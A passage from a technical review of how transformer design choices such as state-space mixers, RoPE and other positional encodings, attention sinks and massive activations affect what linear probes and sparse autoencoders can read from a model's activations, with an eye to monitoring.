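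After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas storing the combinations would have needed 135. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the separation was already visible in the embedding matrix, before any attention. Wider models with room for all 242 dimensions also stored the processes separately.

The team then made separate storage inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are random ends up with correlated beliefs about the five processes, and separate storage loses those correlations. At every noise level, the transformers still went down to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, giving up some accuracy. They stayed there when the noise was low, but slowly added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy when it was high.

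This bias is encouraging for monitoring because when two properties occupy perpendicular subspaces, a probe can read one without interference from the other, and an engineer can change one without disturbing the other. The transformer architecture may not be the cause, since Shai and colleagues also found partly separated representations in plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. Narrow recurrent networks gave almost the same result as transformers, with 10 dimensions holding 95% of the variance, but in wider ones the variance was spread more gradually over many dimensions. LSTMs showed this spreading at smaller widths. The bias toward separate storage may therefore come largely from gradient descent, which was used to train all these networks, while the architecture affects how cleanly the parts separate.

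### State-space models

The main modern alternative to attention is the state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that compresses all its earlier input into a state of fixed size. Mamba is the best-known example. A fixed-size state might force unrelated concepts to share features, which would make the model's internal representations harder to read.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the features of Mamba-130m with those of Pythia-70m, a small transformer. They ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through both models and recorded the tokens on which each feature was active. They then matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one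 is. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a close match.

The matches were not very close. The threshold was 0.35, which the researchers chose after seeing the scores, and the best score was 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a similarity of 0.41 means that they share about 58 of them. The comparison also has no baseline from random pairs, which would have shown whether the matches were closer than chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance, although features in a good sparse autoencoder are active far less often than that.

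The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. This gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match, which raises the scores. The size difference also makes the study's most interesting example harder to interpret. In that example, one Mamba feature responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while its Pythia counterpart responds only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine such patterns in one feature, but they acknowledge that a smaller dictionary could have the same effect. The example is also only a single pair of features. The study gives little reason to think that the two models represent the world very differently, but it is weak evidence that they represent it in the same way.

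In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe state-space models as more opaque because their recurrent structure lacks the explicit neurons that researchers study in transformers. In one test, they disrupted selected parts of the activations in Mamba and GPT-2 Small and measured how well each model could still fill in facts. Mamba's perplexity rose by 46% to 475% across all nine kinds of fact, while GPT-2 Small's fell for seven of the nine.

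This could mean Mamba stores its knowledge in fewer, overlapping directions. But the two models had different training data, so the architecture may not be the cause. The interventions may also have differed in severity, since elsewhere in the paper the selection method picks out 668 of Mamba's 768 subspaces. Mohan and colleagues also show that Mamba can be analyzed. They improved the performance of seven state-space models by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks by amplifying the subspaces they had identified.

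### The mixer or the interface?

The results conflict less if we separate changes to the sequence mixer from changes to the interfaces, which are the operations that combine inputs and read out results. In the mixer, the disc remained when learned attention replaced uniform attention, and the belief geometry remained when recurrence replaced attention, a much larger change. At the interfaces, concatenating two vectors instead of adding them turned the disc into a torus, and using a nonlinear output network eliminated the circle in some runs.

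This pattern may arise because the task and the data determine what a network has to represent, while training shapes each representation to suit the component that reads it. A linear reader can use only a linear code, so any network with a linear reader must linearly encode whatever that component reads. A nonlinear reader can use many different codes, so the random seed may determine which one the network learns.

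One earlier result seems not to fit, since a linear probe for a number's last digit worked on Fu and colleagues' transformer but not on their LSTM. However, the LSTM was helped by residual connections, which carry a layer's input directly to later layers. The difference may therefore come partly from how components access each other's outputs, and not only from attention.

The gap in gradient symmetricity and the spreading in wide recurrent networks suggest that the mixer still has some influence. To measure the two influences properly, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment, for example by training transformers and LSTMs on the same task, each with a linear and a nonlinear output, over many seeds. None of these studies did so. If the explanation is right, changing only the mixer, as with grouped-query attention (where several heads share keys and values), should make little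 difference to linear probes.

Even a linear interface helps a monitor read only the information that the interface uses. For example, an accurate linear output layer makes the next token readable in the final activations. But a monitor usually needs other information, such as whether the model believes what it is writing, and the output layer doesn't have to use that.

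## What do positional encodings do to internal representations?

A transformer's designers can add information about word order to the residual stream, where every later layer and every probe can read it, or supply it only inside attention, when the model compares queries with keys. This choice affects what a probe may pick up besides its target.

### Where position enters

The original 2017 transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token embedding. GPT-2 instead adds a learned vector for each position. RoPE, which *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes as the default today, adds no position vector to the embeddings.

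| Scheme | Where position enters | Position vector in the residual stream from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (GPT-2) | a trained vector joins each token embedding | yes |
| Sinusoidal (original transformer) | a fixed vector joins each token embedding | yes |
| ALiBi | attention scores fall with distance | no |
| RoPE (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) | every layer rotates all query and key coordinates | no |
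| Partial RoPE (Phi-1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite) | every layer rotates some of these coordinates | no |
| None | only the rule against attending to later tokens | no |

A language model with no positional encoding can still compute position, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to all of these, and its value is 1 for the special start token and 0 for every other token. The head's output at the nth position is then 1/n, which it adds to the residual stream. A "no" in the table therefore means only that the designers added no position vector to the residual stream.

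### Why RoPE scores depend only on distance

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For one pair, let φ be the angle from the query's arrow to the key's before any rotation. RoPE turns the query at position m by mθ and the key at position n by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. The angle between them becomes φ + nθ − mθ, so this pair contributes

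|q| |k| cos(φ − θ(m − n))

to the attention score. Rotation leaves the lengths alone, and the positions appear only as the difference m − n. For example, let θ be 30 degrees and let both arrows start as (1, 0). A query at position 5 and a key at position 3 end up at 150 and 90 degrees, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the arrows are again 60 degrees apart, and the dot product is again 0.5.

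A head adds up the contributions of all its pairs, which turn at different speeds. In the usual setting, pair i (counting from 0) of a head with d rotated coordinates turns by 10,000^(−2i/d) radians per token. The fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token and completes a circle in about six tokens. In a head with 128 coordinates, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens.

RoPE's use of pairs is quite general. *A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025) shows that for text, any scheme that steadily rotates the whole query and key with position is equivalent to RoPE with suitable rotation speeds, because the rest of the rotation can be absorbed into the weights.

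### Coordinate pairs with a fixed frequency

Without RoPE, an engineer can multiply a head's queries by any invertible matrix M and its keys by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, and every attention score stays the same. RoPE puts a rotation R, which depends on the distance between the tokens, in the middle of the product. After the same change, the score is

qᵀ Mᵀ R (M⁻¹)ᵀ k

The two matrices cancel if MᵀR = RMᵀ at every distance. This holds when M rotates a pair of coordinates or scales both equally. It fails when M stretches only one coordinate of a pair or mixes two pairs that R rotates at different speeds.

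*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for almost all weights, reordering the heads is the only other change to the queries and keys that preserves the function. In a head with 128 coordinates, the engineer can therefore choose only 128 numbers (an angle and a scale for each of 64 pairs) instead of 16,384 (the entries of M). Sinusoidal encodings don't reduce the engineer's freedom, because they only shift attention's input. The values also keep their full freedom under RoPE, which doesn't rotate them. The same reasoning suggests that in partial RoPE the unrotated coordinates of queries and keys remain free too.

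RoPE therefore gives queries and keys preferred planes, but not preferred axes within them. Pair 12, for example, rotates at the same speed in every head and layer of a model, and in any other model with the same settings, so an analyst can compare it across them without searching for a match. A single coordinate within a pair still has no fixed meaning, and neither does the length of a key on its own, because rescaling the query can offset it. None of the permitted maps change the angle φ or the product |q||k|, so these are the safest quantities to read.

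### What trained models do with the pairs

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in Gemma 7B, which has 128 pairs per head, on ten Shakespeare quotations. The slowest-rotating pairs were by far the longest. Fast-rotating pairs contributed visibly mainly in the first and last layers, in heads that attend by position alone.

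Such a head is easy to build by setting φ equal to θ in every pair. Each cosine then reaches its maximum when the query is one token after the key, so the head attends to the previous token. One head in Gemma's first layer does this, and another, with φ near zero, attends to the current token. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding can do neither reliably, because when a text repeats one token, all the keys are identical and the head attends to them all equally.

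They suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, because a match between a query and a key survives in them over long distances. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch and stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity on the Wiki data set fell from 4.463 to 4.441, compared with 4.859 for a model with no positional encoding. The model evidently doesn't need those rotations, which fits the idea but doesn't show what the pairs contain.

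Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that many of the large slow pairs are rotary offset features, which lower the attention scores of distant tokens. He averaged the queries and keys over all positions and examined how each pair's contribution to the score changes with distance. A pair is a rotary offset feature if its contribution at every distance above zero, up to the context length, stays below its value at distance zero. Without these features, the faster pairs might raise the scores of distant tokens again as they complete a rotation.

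Two conditions follow from the cosine formula. The pair must not complete a full turn within the context, or its contribution would return to its starting value:

θ < 2π / context length

The starting angle φ must also be large enough that 2φ − 360° exceeds the total rotation over the context. As the distance grows, the angle shrinks from φ. The cosine falls until the angle reaches 180° and then rises, returning to its starting value after a rotation of 2φ − 360°.

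Phi-1, a small model with 16 rotated pairs per head and a context of 2,048 tokens, is a good example. Its pair 12 turns 0.001 radians per token, or 117 degrees over the whole context, so φ has to exceed 180 + 117/2 ≈ 239 degrees. At 240 degrees, the cosine starts at −0.5, reaches −1 about halfway through the context and ends at −0.54. Pair 12 has large queries and keys in many heads across many layers, at similar angles.

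Jonasson then checked how many unusually long key pairs meet these conditions:

| Model | Share of pairs slow enough | Share of long key pairs that are slow enough | Share that also meet the angle condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 92% | 66% |

Allowing an error of 6 degrees in the angle raises the figures in the last column to between 84% and 94%. The formula uses only the context length and the speed, yet it predicts well where the large values appear in quite different models.

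These results suggest that not all slow pairs carry meaning. An offset pair has nearly the same direction for most tokens, so it reveals little about what they mean. The exceptions include tokens that attract a lot of attention. Other slow pairs may well match content, as Barbero and colleagues suspect. An analyst can infer from a pair's speed which distances it can distinguish, but has to establish its role separately for each head.

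### Large values in queries and keys

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) called a query or key coordinate massive if its size over a whole text was more than five times the head's average. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other models with RoPE, they found massive values concentrated in the slow pairs, at similar places in different heads. These models' value vectors did not show this pattern, and neither did the queries and keys of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which do not use RoPE.

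Jin and colleagues also replaced the massive values with an average while the model read its prompt. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 4.0%, and accuracy at finding a six-digit key in a short text fell from 100% to 9%. Accuracy on questions about which country a city is in fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. They conclude that massive values matter more for using knowledge from the prompt than for recalling knowledge stored in the weights.

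The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The city questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about half on them but would rarely succeed in mathematics. Accuracy at judging film reviews fell to 11%, far below what guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give, which suggests the model had stopped producing usable answers. In addition, the control in one set of tests replaced the smallest values, which disturbs a vector much less.

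The released models differ in many ways besides RoPE, but one pair of models comes closer to isolating its effect. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) shows that developers can remove RoPE from a trained model and restore its performance with brief further training. *Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with a version modified this way. The modified model had 39% fewer massive values in queries and 11% fewer in keys, while the number in value vectors hardly changed. Setting the massive values to zero raised perplexity from 1.3 to about 1,500 in the original model, but only from 1.5 to 23 in the modified one.

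RoPE seems to make a model depend on these values, but most of them remained. Both models learned their weights with RoPE, so the comparison can't show whether a model trained without it would develop them.

### The position curve in GPT-2

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran passages from old books through GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B. They averaged the residual stream over passages and middle layers, leaving one vector per position, and plotted every pair of the six strongest directions. GPT-2's positions formed a smooth helix, visible in all 15 plots. LLaMa has no position-embedding vectors, and its early positions formed a long tail that ran into a dense cloud. This pattern disappeared after the first few directions.

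Ning and colleagues can't tell whether RoPE causes the tail. The tail might instead appear because each token averages over more predecessors as the text goes on. The signal 1/n from the start of this section would behave this way, since it drops from 1 to 0.1 over the first ten tokens and then barely changes. A probe on LLaMa might therefore distinguish the 3rd token from the 10th much more easily than the 1,003rd from the 1,010th.

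### Experiments that compare encodings

The most detailed comparison is of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Every patch can attend to every other. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) examined four models with learned absolute position vectors and four with RoPE, which rotates half the coordinate pairs by a patch's row and half by its column.

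In the models with absolute positional encodings, sparse autoencoders found about 20 features, out of 3,840, that together work like a coordinate system. In the main model, most of these features respond to one or two neighbouring rows or columns. A linear probe on that model could identify a patch's exact position among 196 with 99.7% accuracy. Setting these features to zero cut the probe's accuracy to 22.9%, while removing the same number of random features left it at 99.1%. Swapping the features between patches cut image-classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points, so the models use them to classify images.

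The RoPE models had no such features. This is weak evidence on its own, because the autoencoders reconstructed those models poorly enough to distort the spatial structure. The interventions provide stronger evidence. When the team switched off the row rotations in every layer, a probe for the row fell to chance, while a probe for the column lost at most 7 points. When they switched off all rotations in only the first six of twelve layers, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost structure. Position is thus easy to read in the absolute models, while in the RoPE models it is easy to remove cleanly by switching off the rotations in every layer.

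The autoencoder results would be stronger evidence if the models had differed only in their positional encoding, but their training also varied. Mannes and colleagues included a pair trained with the same recipe, but used it only to compare how spatial structure grows with depth. The absolute models have this structure from the input onward, while the RoPE models build most of it over the first four layers.

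In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only the positional encoding. They trained a six-layer language-style transformer with six different encodings, over five seeds, to report the distance between two marked words. With RoPE, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. The model without an encoding had no such head. Circuit analysis would be easier with RoPE in this case, because an analyst would need very few components to explain how the model handles position. The result may not apply to ordinary text, since Gu and colleagues found this pattern only when the task required position.

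*No Free Swap* (2026) found almost no difference between learned absolute vectors and RoPE in a matched test on real text. It trained two small transformers on WikiText from the same seed, one with each encoding, and measured how much the output changes when two layers are swapped, relative to when one layer replaces another. The average ratios were 0.87 and 0.96. But both models were poor, with perplexities of 549 and 598, and the measure concerns the similarity of layers, which might not affect what a probe can read. No study seems to have applied the same probes and autoencoders to two well-trained language models that differ only in their encoding.

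Without such a pair, it is easy to misattribute differences between models to the encoding. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied how Gemma 2 and Qwen3-4B represent ordered quantities such as the indentation of code. They measured how much each attention head's query matrix rearranges the distances between indentation levels, on a scale where 0 means not at all. The maximum was 0.80 in Qwen and 0.21 to 0.33 in two Gemma models, although probes read indentation with about 94% accuracy in all three. Bassi and Tomar suggest RoPE as a possible reason but didn't test it. The presence of RoPE can't explain the difference, because Jin and colleagues list Gemma 2 as a RoPE model too. The models also differ in their number of heads and their training data.

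### When a probe reads position by mistake

Suppose a team trains a probe for deception on conversations in which the lies tend to come late. In a model with absolute vectors, an early-layer activation is roughly the sum of a content part c and a position part p, so the probe's score splits in two:

w · (c + p) = w · c + w · p

If late positions have a larger w · p, the probe can score well in training by reading p. It will then raise false alarms in long, honest conversations and miss lies near the beginning. Tests on held-out conversations with the same pattern would not reveal the problem.

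This mistake is easiest to make with learned and sinusoidal encodings, which add p to the stream before the first layer runs. With RoPE, attention can still write position into the stream. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, row and column probes on the RoPE models were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image and 14% to 56% accurate in the interior, where chance is 7%. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a single attention layer to output each patch's coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and RoPE encodings but failed with ALiBi and with no encoding, so these last two options may be the safest for images. In a language model, though, the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, can supply position whatever the encoding.

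Measurements on released models do not give a neat ranking. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, cut two overlapping crops from the same picture, so that identical pixels landed at different positions, and measured the cosine similarity of their activations:

| Model | Encoding | Crops offset by 1 | Crops offset by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | relative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
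| SAM | absolute | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3 | rotary | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| MLCD | rotary | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Swin | relative | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| DINOv2 | absolute | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Models with the same type of encoding can appear at opposite ends of the table, so other parts of their design or training must matter a lot. Shi and colleagues attribute all loss of similarity to position, but the crops also have different surroundings, and attention mixes information from those surroundings into each patch.

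A team can test directly whether its own probe relies on position by balancing the positions of positive and negative examples, measuring how well position alone predicts the labels, and putting neutral text of different lengths before the same statement to see whether the score changes. Other shortcuts need similar checks. Bassi and Tomar's probe for how deeply a bracket is nested was at least 99% accurate in training but only 53% to 57% accurate on new examples, probably because it had learned which bracket characters go with which depth.

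## How do changes to attention affect sinks and extreme activations?

Like position, attention sinks and massive activations are signals in a transformer's activations that have little to do with what the text means. An attention sink is a token that receives much attention while contributing little content. In many models, heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. A few coordinates of that token's activation vector also grow to hundreds or thousands of times their usual size, and these are called massive activations. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that sinks also appear in image models, where they fall on plain background patches. A designer can weaken or remove both effects by changing attention, but it is less clear whether this makes the model easier to read.

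### Attention that has to go somewhere

Softmax turns a token's attention score s into a weight by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all the tokens. Suppose a head compares its query with three tokens and gets a score of −4 for each, so none is a good match. Each e^−4 is only about 0.018, but dividing it by their sum, 0.055, gives each token a third of the weight. The head then adds an average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream. Three scores of +4 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

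In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. The three tokens now get a total of 0.055/1.055, or about 5% of the weight, and the other 95% isn't assigned to any token. Wang (2026) explains in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that this is the same as adding a phantom token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero.

A model with ordinary softmax can use a real token in a similar way. If the first token has a score of 4 in this head, it gets 99.9% of the weight, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Wang found this pattern in a model with 124 million parameters, where the first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. When each head had a phantom token with a learned score, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the ratio rose to 0.99 and attention to the first token fell from 6.0% to 0.5%. The phantom token's share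 of attention grew with model size, from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million.

The first token is a convenient sink because of the causal mask, according to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*. It can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens get an average of several vectors, which is shorter when the vectors point in different directions. If the values have length 1 and any two have an expected dot product of α², the expected squared length of the output is

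α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ²

where the pᵢ are the attention weights. For α² = 0.25 and four equal weights this is 0.44, compared with 1 for the first token. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. Feed-forward layers then amplify the difference.

The Llama models form a sink even without a special start token. When Peng and colleagues removed that token, the sink was weaker in the first two layers but almost unchanged in later ones. In Mistral 7B, the sink nearly disappeared, perhaps because the model's tokens attend only to a sliding window of recent text. The share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average (the sink rate) fell from 87% to 2%.

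### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for some tasks sinks are unavoidable, not an accident of training. In one such task, each sequence begins with a start token and contains one trigger token. The model has to output the average of all tokens so far, except the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Some real heads behave similarly, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

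The theorem assumes that

- separate coordinates mark the start token, the trigger and the ordinary tokens;
- the other coordinates hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density, except in the start token, where they are zero;
- the model consists only of attention layers;
- its error is small even on the worst input and position.

For a one-layer model, the theorem guarantees a sink when the error is small enough: for any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level below which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every position except the trigger gives the start token at least 1 − ε of its attention. For a model with several layers, the guarantee covers only one position in one layer.

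The shortest case, a start token followed by an ordinary token z and then the trigger, shows why. The start token attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value must contribute nothing. The output at z must also be zero, so either z attends almost entirely to the start token, or the value and output matrices map z to nearly zero. In the second case, the model fails at the trigger because the correct output there depends on z.

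ReLU attention applies ReLU to the scores instead of softmax, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer model of this kind that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token, and small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The proof for softmax extends to other attention rules if the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. The theorem doesn't cover softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, because the sum of its weights can fall toward zero. It also leaves out feed-forward layers, which might give a language model other ways to cancel an unwanted output.

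### Alternatives to softmax

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, propose the weights

ReLU(e^s − 1) / Σ |e^s − 1|

A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator. Three tokens that each score −4 therefore all get zero weight. With scores of 1, −4 and −4, the first token gets a weight of 1.72/3.68, or 47%, and the other two get zero.

The team compared several designs in short training runs with 340 million parameters (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3):

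| Attention | Sink rate | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 | 6,453 |
| Softmax with an extra 1 | 16.4% | 84 | 574 |
| Learned phantom score, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 107 | 1,800 |
| ReLU softmax | 4.6% | 61 | 453 |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 49 | 136 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 | 282 |

Another variant supports the explanation based on the sum of the weights. It gives negative scores zero weight but also drops them from the denominator, so the remaining weights sum to one again. Its sink rate was 25.6%, and its largest activation was 312, higher than with softmax.

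These runs were too short for useful benchmark scores. In longer runs, softpick kept its sink rate of zero but scaled poorly. Its training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's at 340 million parameters but 0.12 higher at 1.8 billion, where accuracy on four benchmarks was also 2.5 to 6 points lower. About 21% of the larger model's heads produced almost no output for nearly all tokens. Long texts may also be a problem, because irrelevant tokens dilute the weight of relevant ones. If 100 tokens score −4, a token that scores 1 gets a weight of less than 2%.

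### Gated attention

A gate keeps softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. A head can then attend anywhere and still add almost nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested many versions in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token:

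| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per output coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

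The gate in the last row still adds a nonlinearity and improves perplexity, but it can't shut a head off, and the sink remains. Wang's proposed explanation for the value gate's result is that the gate depends only on the token being read, so it can't account for whether that token is relevant to the current query.

Qiu and colleagues also trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13, and the gated model had no attention sink. Unlike softpick, gating has removed sinks at a realistic scale without making the model worse.

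### One effect without the other

Massive activations and sinks usually occur on the same tokens, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how normalisation links them. In the models they examined, one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones, write huge values into a few coordinates of the residual stream, where they stay until late blocks cancel them. Before each attention or feed-forward block, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. This turns (1000, 3, −2) into about (1.73, 0.01, 0.00) and (1000, −5, 4) into about (1.73, −0.01, 0.01). The two tokens' vectors become almost identical, so their keys do too, and a head can learn to send its spare attention to that nearly constant key.

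The link is not a necessary one. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on the input side | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Elementwise tanh-like function instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
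| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Gate on each output coordinate | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the extreme values but left the sinks. Training only on predictions with a long preceding context cut the sink rate by more than two-thirds, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when a prediction depends on nearby words. Because restricting the predictions changed the training objective, architecture alone doesn't determine sinks or extreme activations. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also matters, and without it the largest activation was 12,275. The optimiser also causes some outlier coordinates, which a change to attention may not remove.

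Instead of trying to remove sinks, Peng and colleagues designed two training methods that make the first-token sink form sooner. Both improved on the standard transformer and performed about as well as gated attention. One method reserves a fixed set of residual-stream coordinates for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. An analyst would then know in advance which coordinates belong to the sink, which might be almost as useful as having no sink.

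### Attention across layers

Some newer models replace the plain sum in the residual stream with attention residuals, in which each layer reads a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs. A second softmax sets the weights, which also have to sum to one, so the model can't lower all of them at once.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove that this second softmax must sometimes concentrate on one layer. Suppose that the average has to stay within δ of some reference state. One layer's output is within b₀ of that state, and all the others are at least b₁ away from it in a common direction. The weight of the close layer is then at least

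(b₁ − δ) / (b₀ + b₁)

If b₁ is 1 and the other two are 0.1, this is 0.82. The assumption of a common direction is strong. If outputs differed from the reference state in opposite directions, their differences could cancel without any concentration.

The researchers added attention residuals to existing models and continued training them. Llama 3.2 1B then had an average kurtosis of 92 and a largest activation of 84. Adding 1 to the denominators of both softmaxes reduced these to 3.0 and 12.5, with almost the same perplexity. But a method that changed only the softmax over tokens reached 3.1 and 13.8, so also correcting the second softmax made little difference. Luo and colleagues report a kurtosis of around 3 for the original model, which suggests that attention residuals amplify outliers. That figure is surprisingly low, though, given the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found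 in other Llama models. The evidence that attention residuals strengthen sinks is weaker, since it comes mainly from looking at a few attention maps.

### What extreme values do to a monitor

A single extreme coordinate can make very different states look alike. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although they have nothing in common outside the first coordinate. Their lengths don't distinguish them either, because both are almost exactly 100.

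Linear probes are less vulnerable, since training can give the extreme coordinate a weight near zero. But even with a weight of 0.01, an activation of 1,000 adds 10 to a token's score, which could dominate an average over a short prompt.

Sparse autoencoders have more serious problems. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers lay along a single direction, which they attribute to massive activations. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance by reproducing little besides that direction. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the roughly 0.11% that lay outside the main direction.

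The same direction also makes the features unreliable. An autoencoder can build the signal (10, 0) from one feature along (1, 0), or from two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a strength of 5. Both versions are exact, so the random seed can determine which one the autoencoder learns. If an analyst removes one of the two features, the other leaves an error of 5 in the second coordinate, where there was no signal. This error makes the model's predictions worse, so the removed feature looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run. In the five worst-affected models, 50 features chosen at random would include only 19 to 27 without a match.

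In some models, leaving out the first token stops a single direction from dominating the variance. It cut the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the main direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards works more generally. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features recurred, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

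Long activation vectors cause a related problem. A standard autoencoder scores a feature by its dot product with the activation vector, so a poor match (a cosine of 0.3) on a vector of length 100 scores 30, while a good match (0.9) on a vector of length 10 scores only 9. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) let the autoencoder learn how much the vector's length should affect the score, and the learned effect was very small. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 67% to 81% with no loss in reconstruction, though the standard version did better on sentiment. A language model judged about a fifth of the features in each version interpretable, so the gain was in matching known concepts.

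Coordinates that are large for nearly every token can instead keep features from activating. If a feature has a weight of −1 on a coordinate that is always near 50, that coordinate lowers the feature's score by about 50, so the feature may never activate. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured the ratio of the average activation's size to the variation around it. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio strongly predicted how many features were dead at the start of training, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two definitions of dead.

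These findings give good reason to expect that autoencoders would work better on models without massive activations. But no study seems to have fitted the same probes or autoencoders to a sink-free model and a matching ordinary one. Researchers have shown that changes to attention produce cleaner activations, but not that they improve monitoring. A fair test would also need to compare the redesigned model with an ordinary one whose autoencoder uses the remedies above, since those take much less compute than training a new model.

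The sink rate would not reliably predict how well an autoencoder does on a model. The model that Sun and colleagues trained only on long contexts had few sinks but larger activations than the baseline, so an autoencoder might do worse on it. Extra normalisation leaves the sinks in place but might help an autoencoder about as much as gating does.

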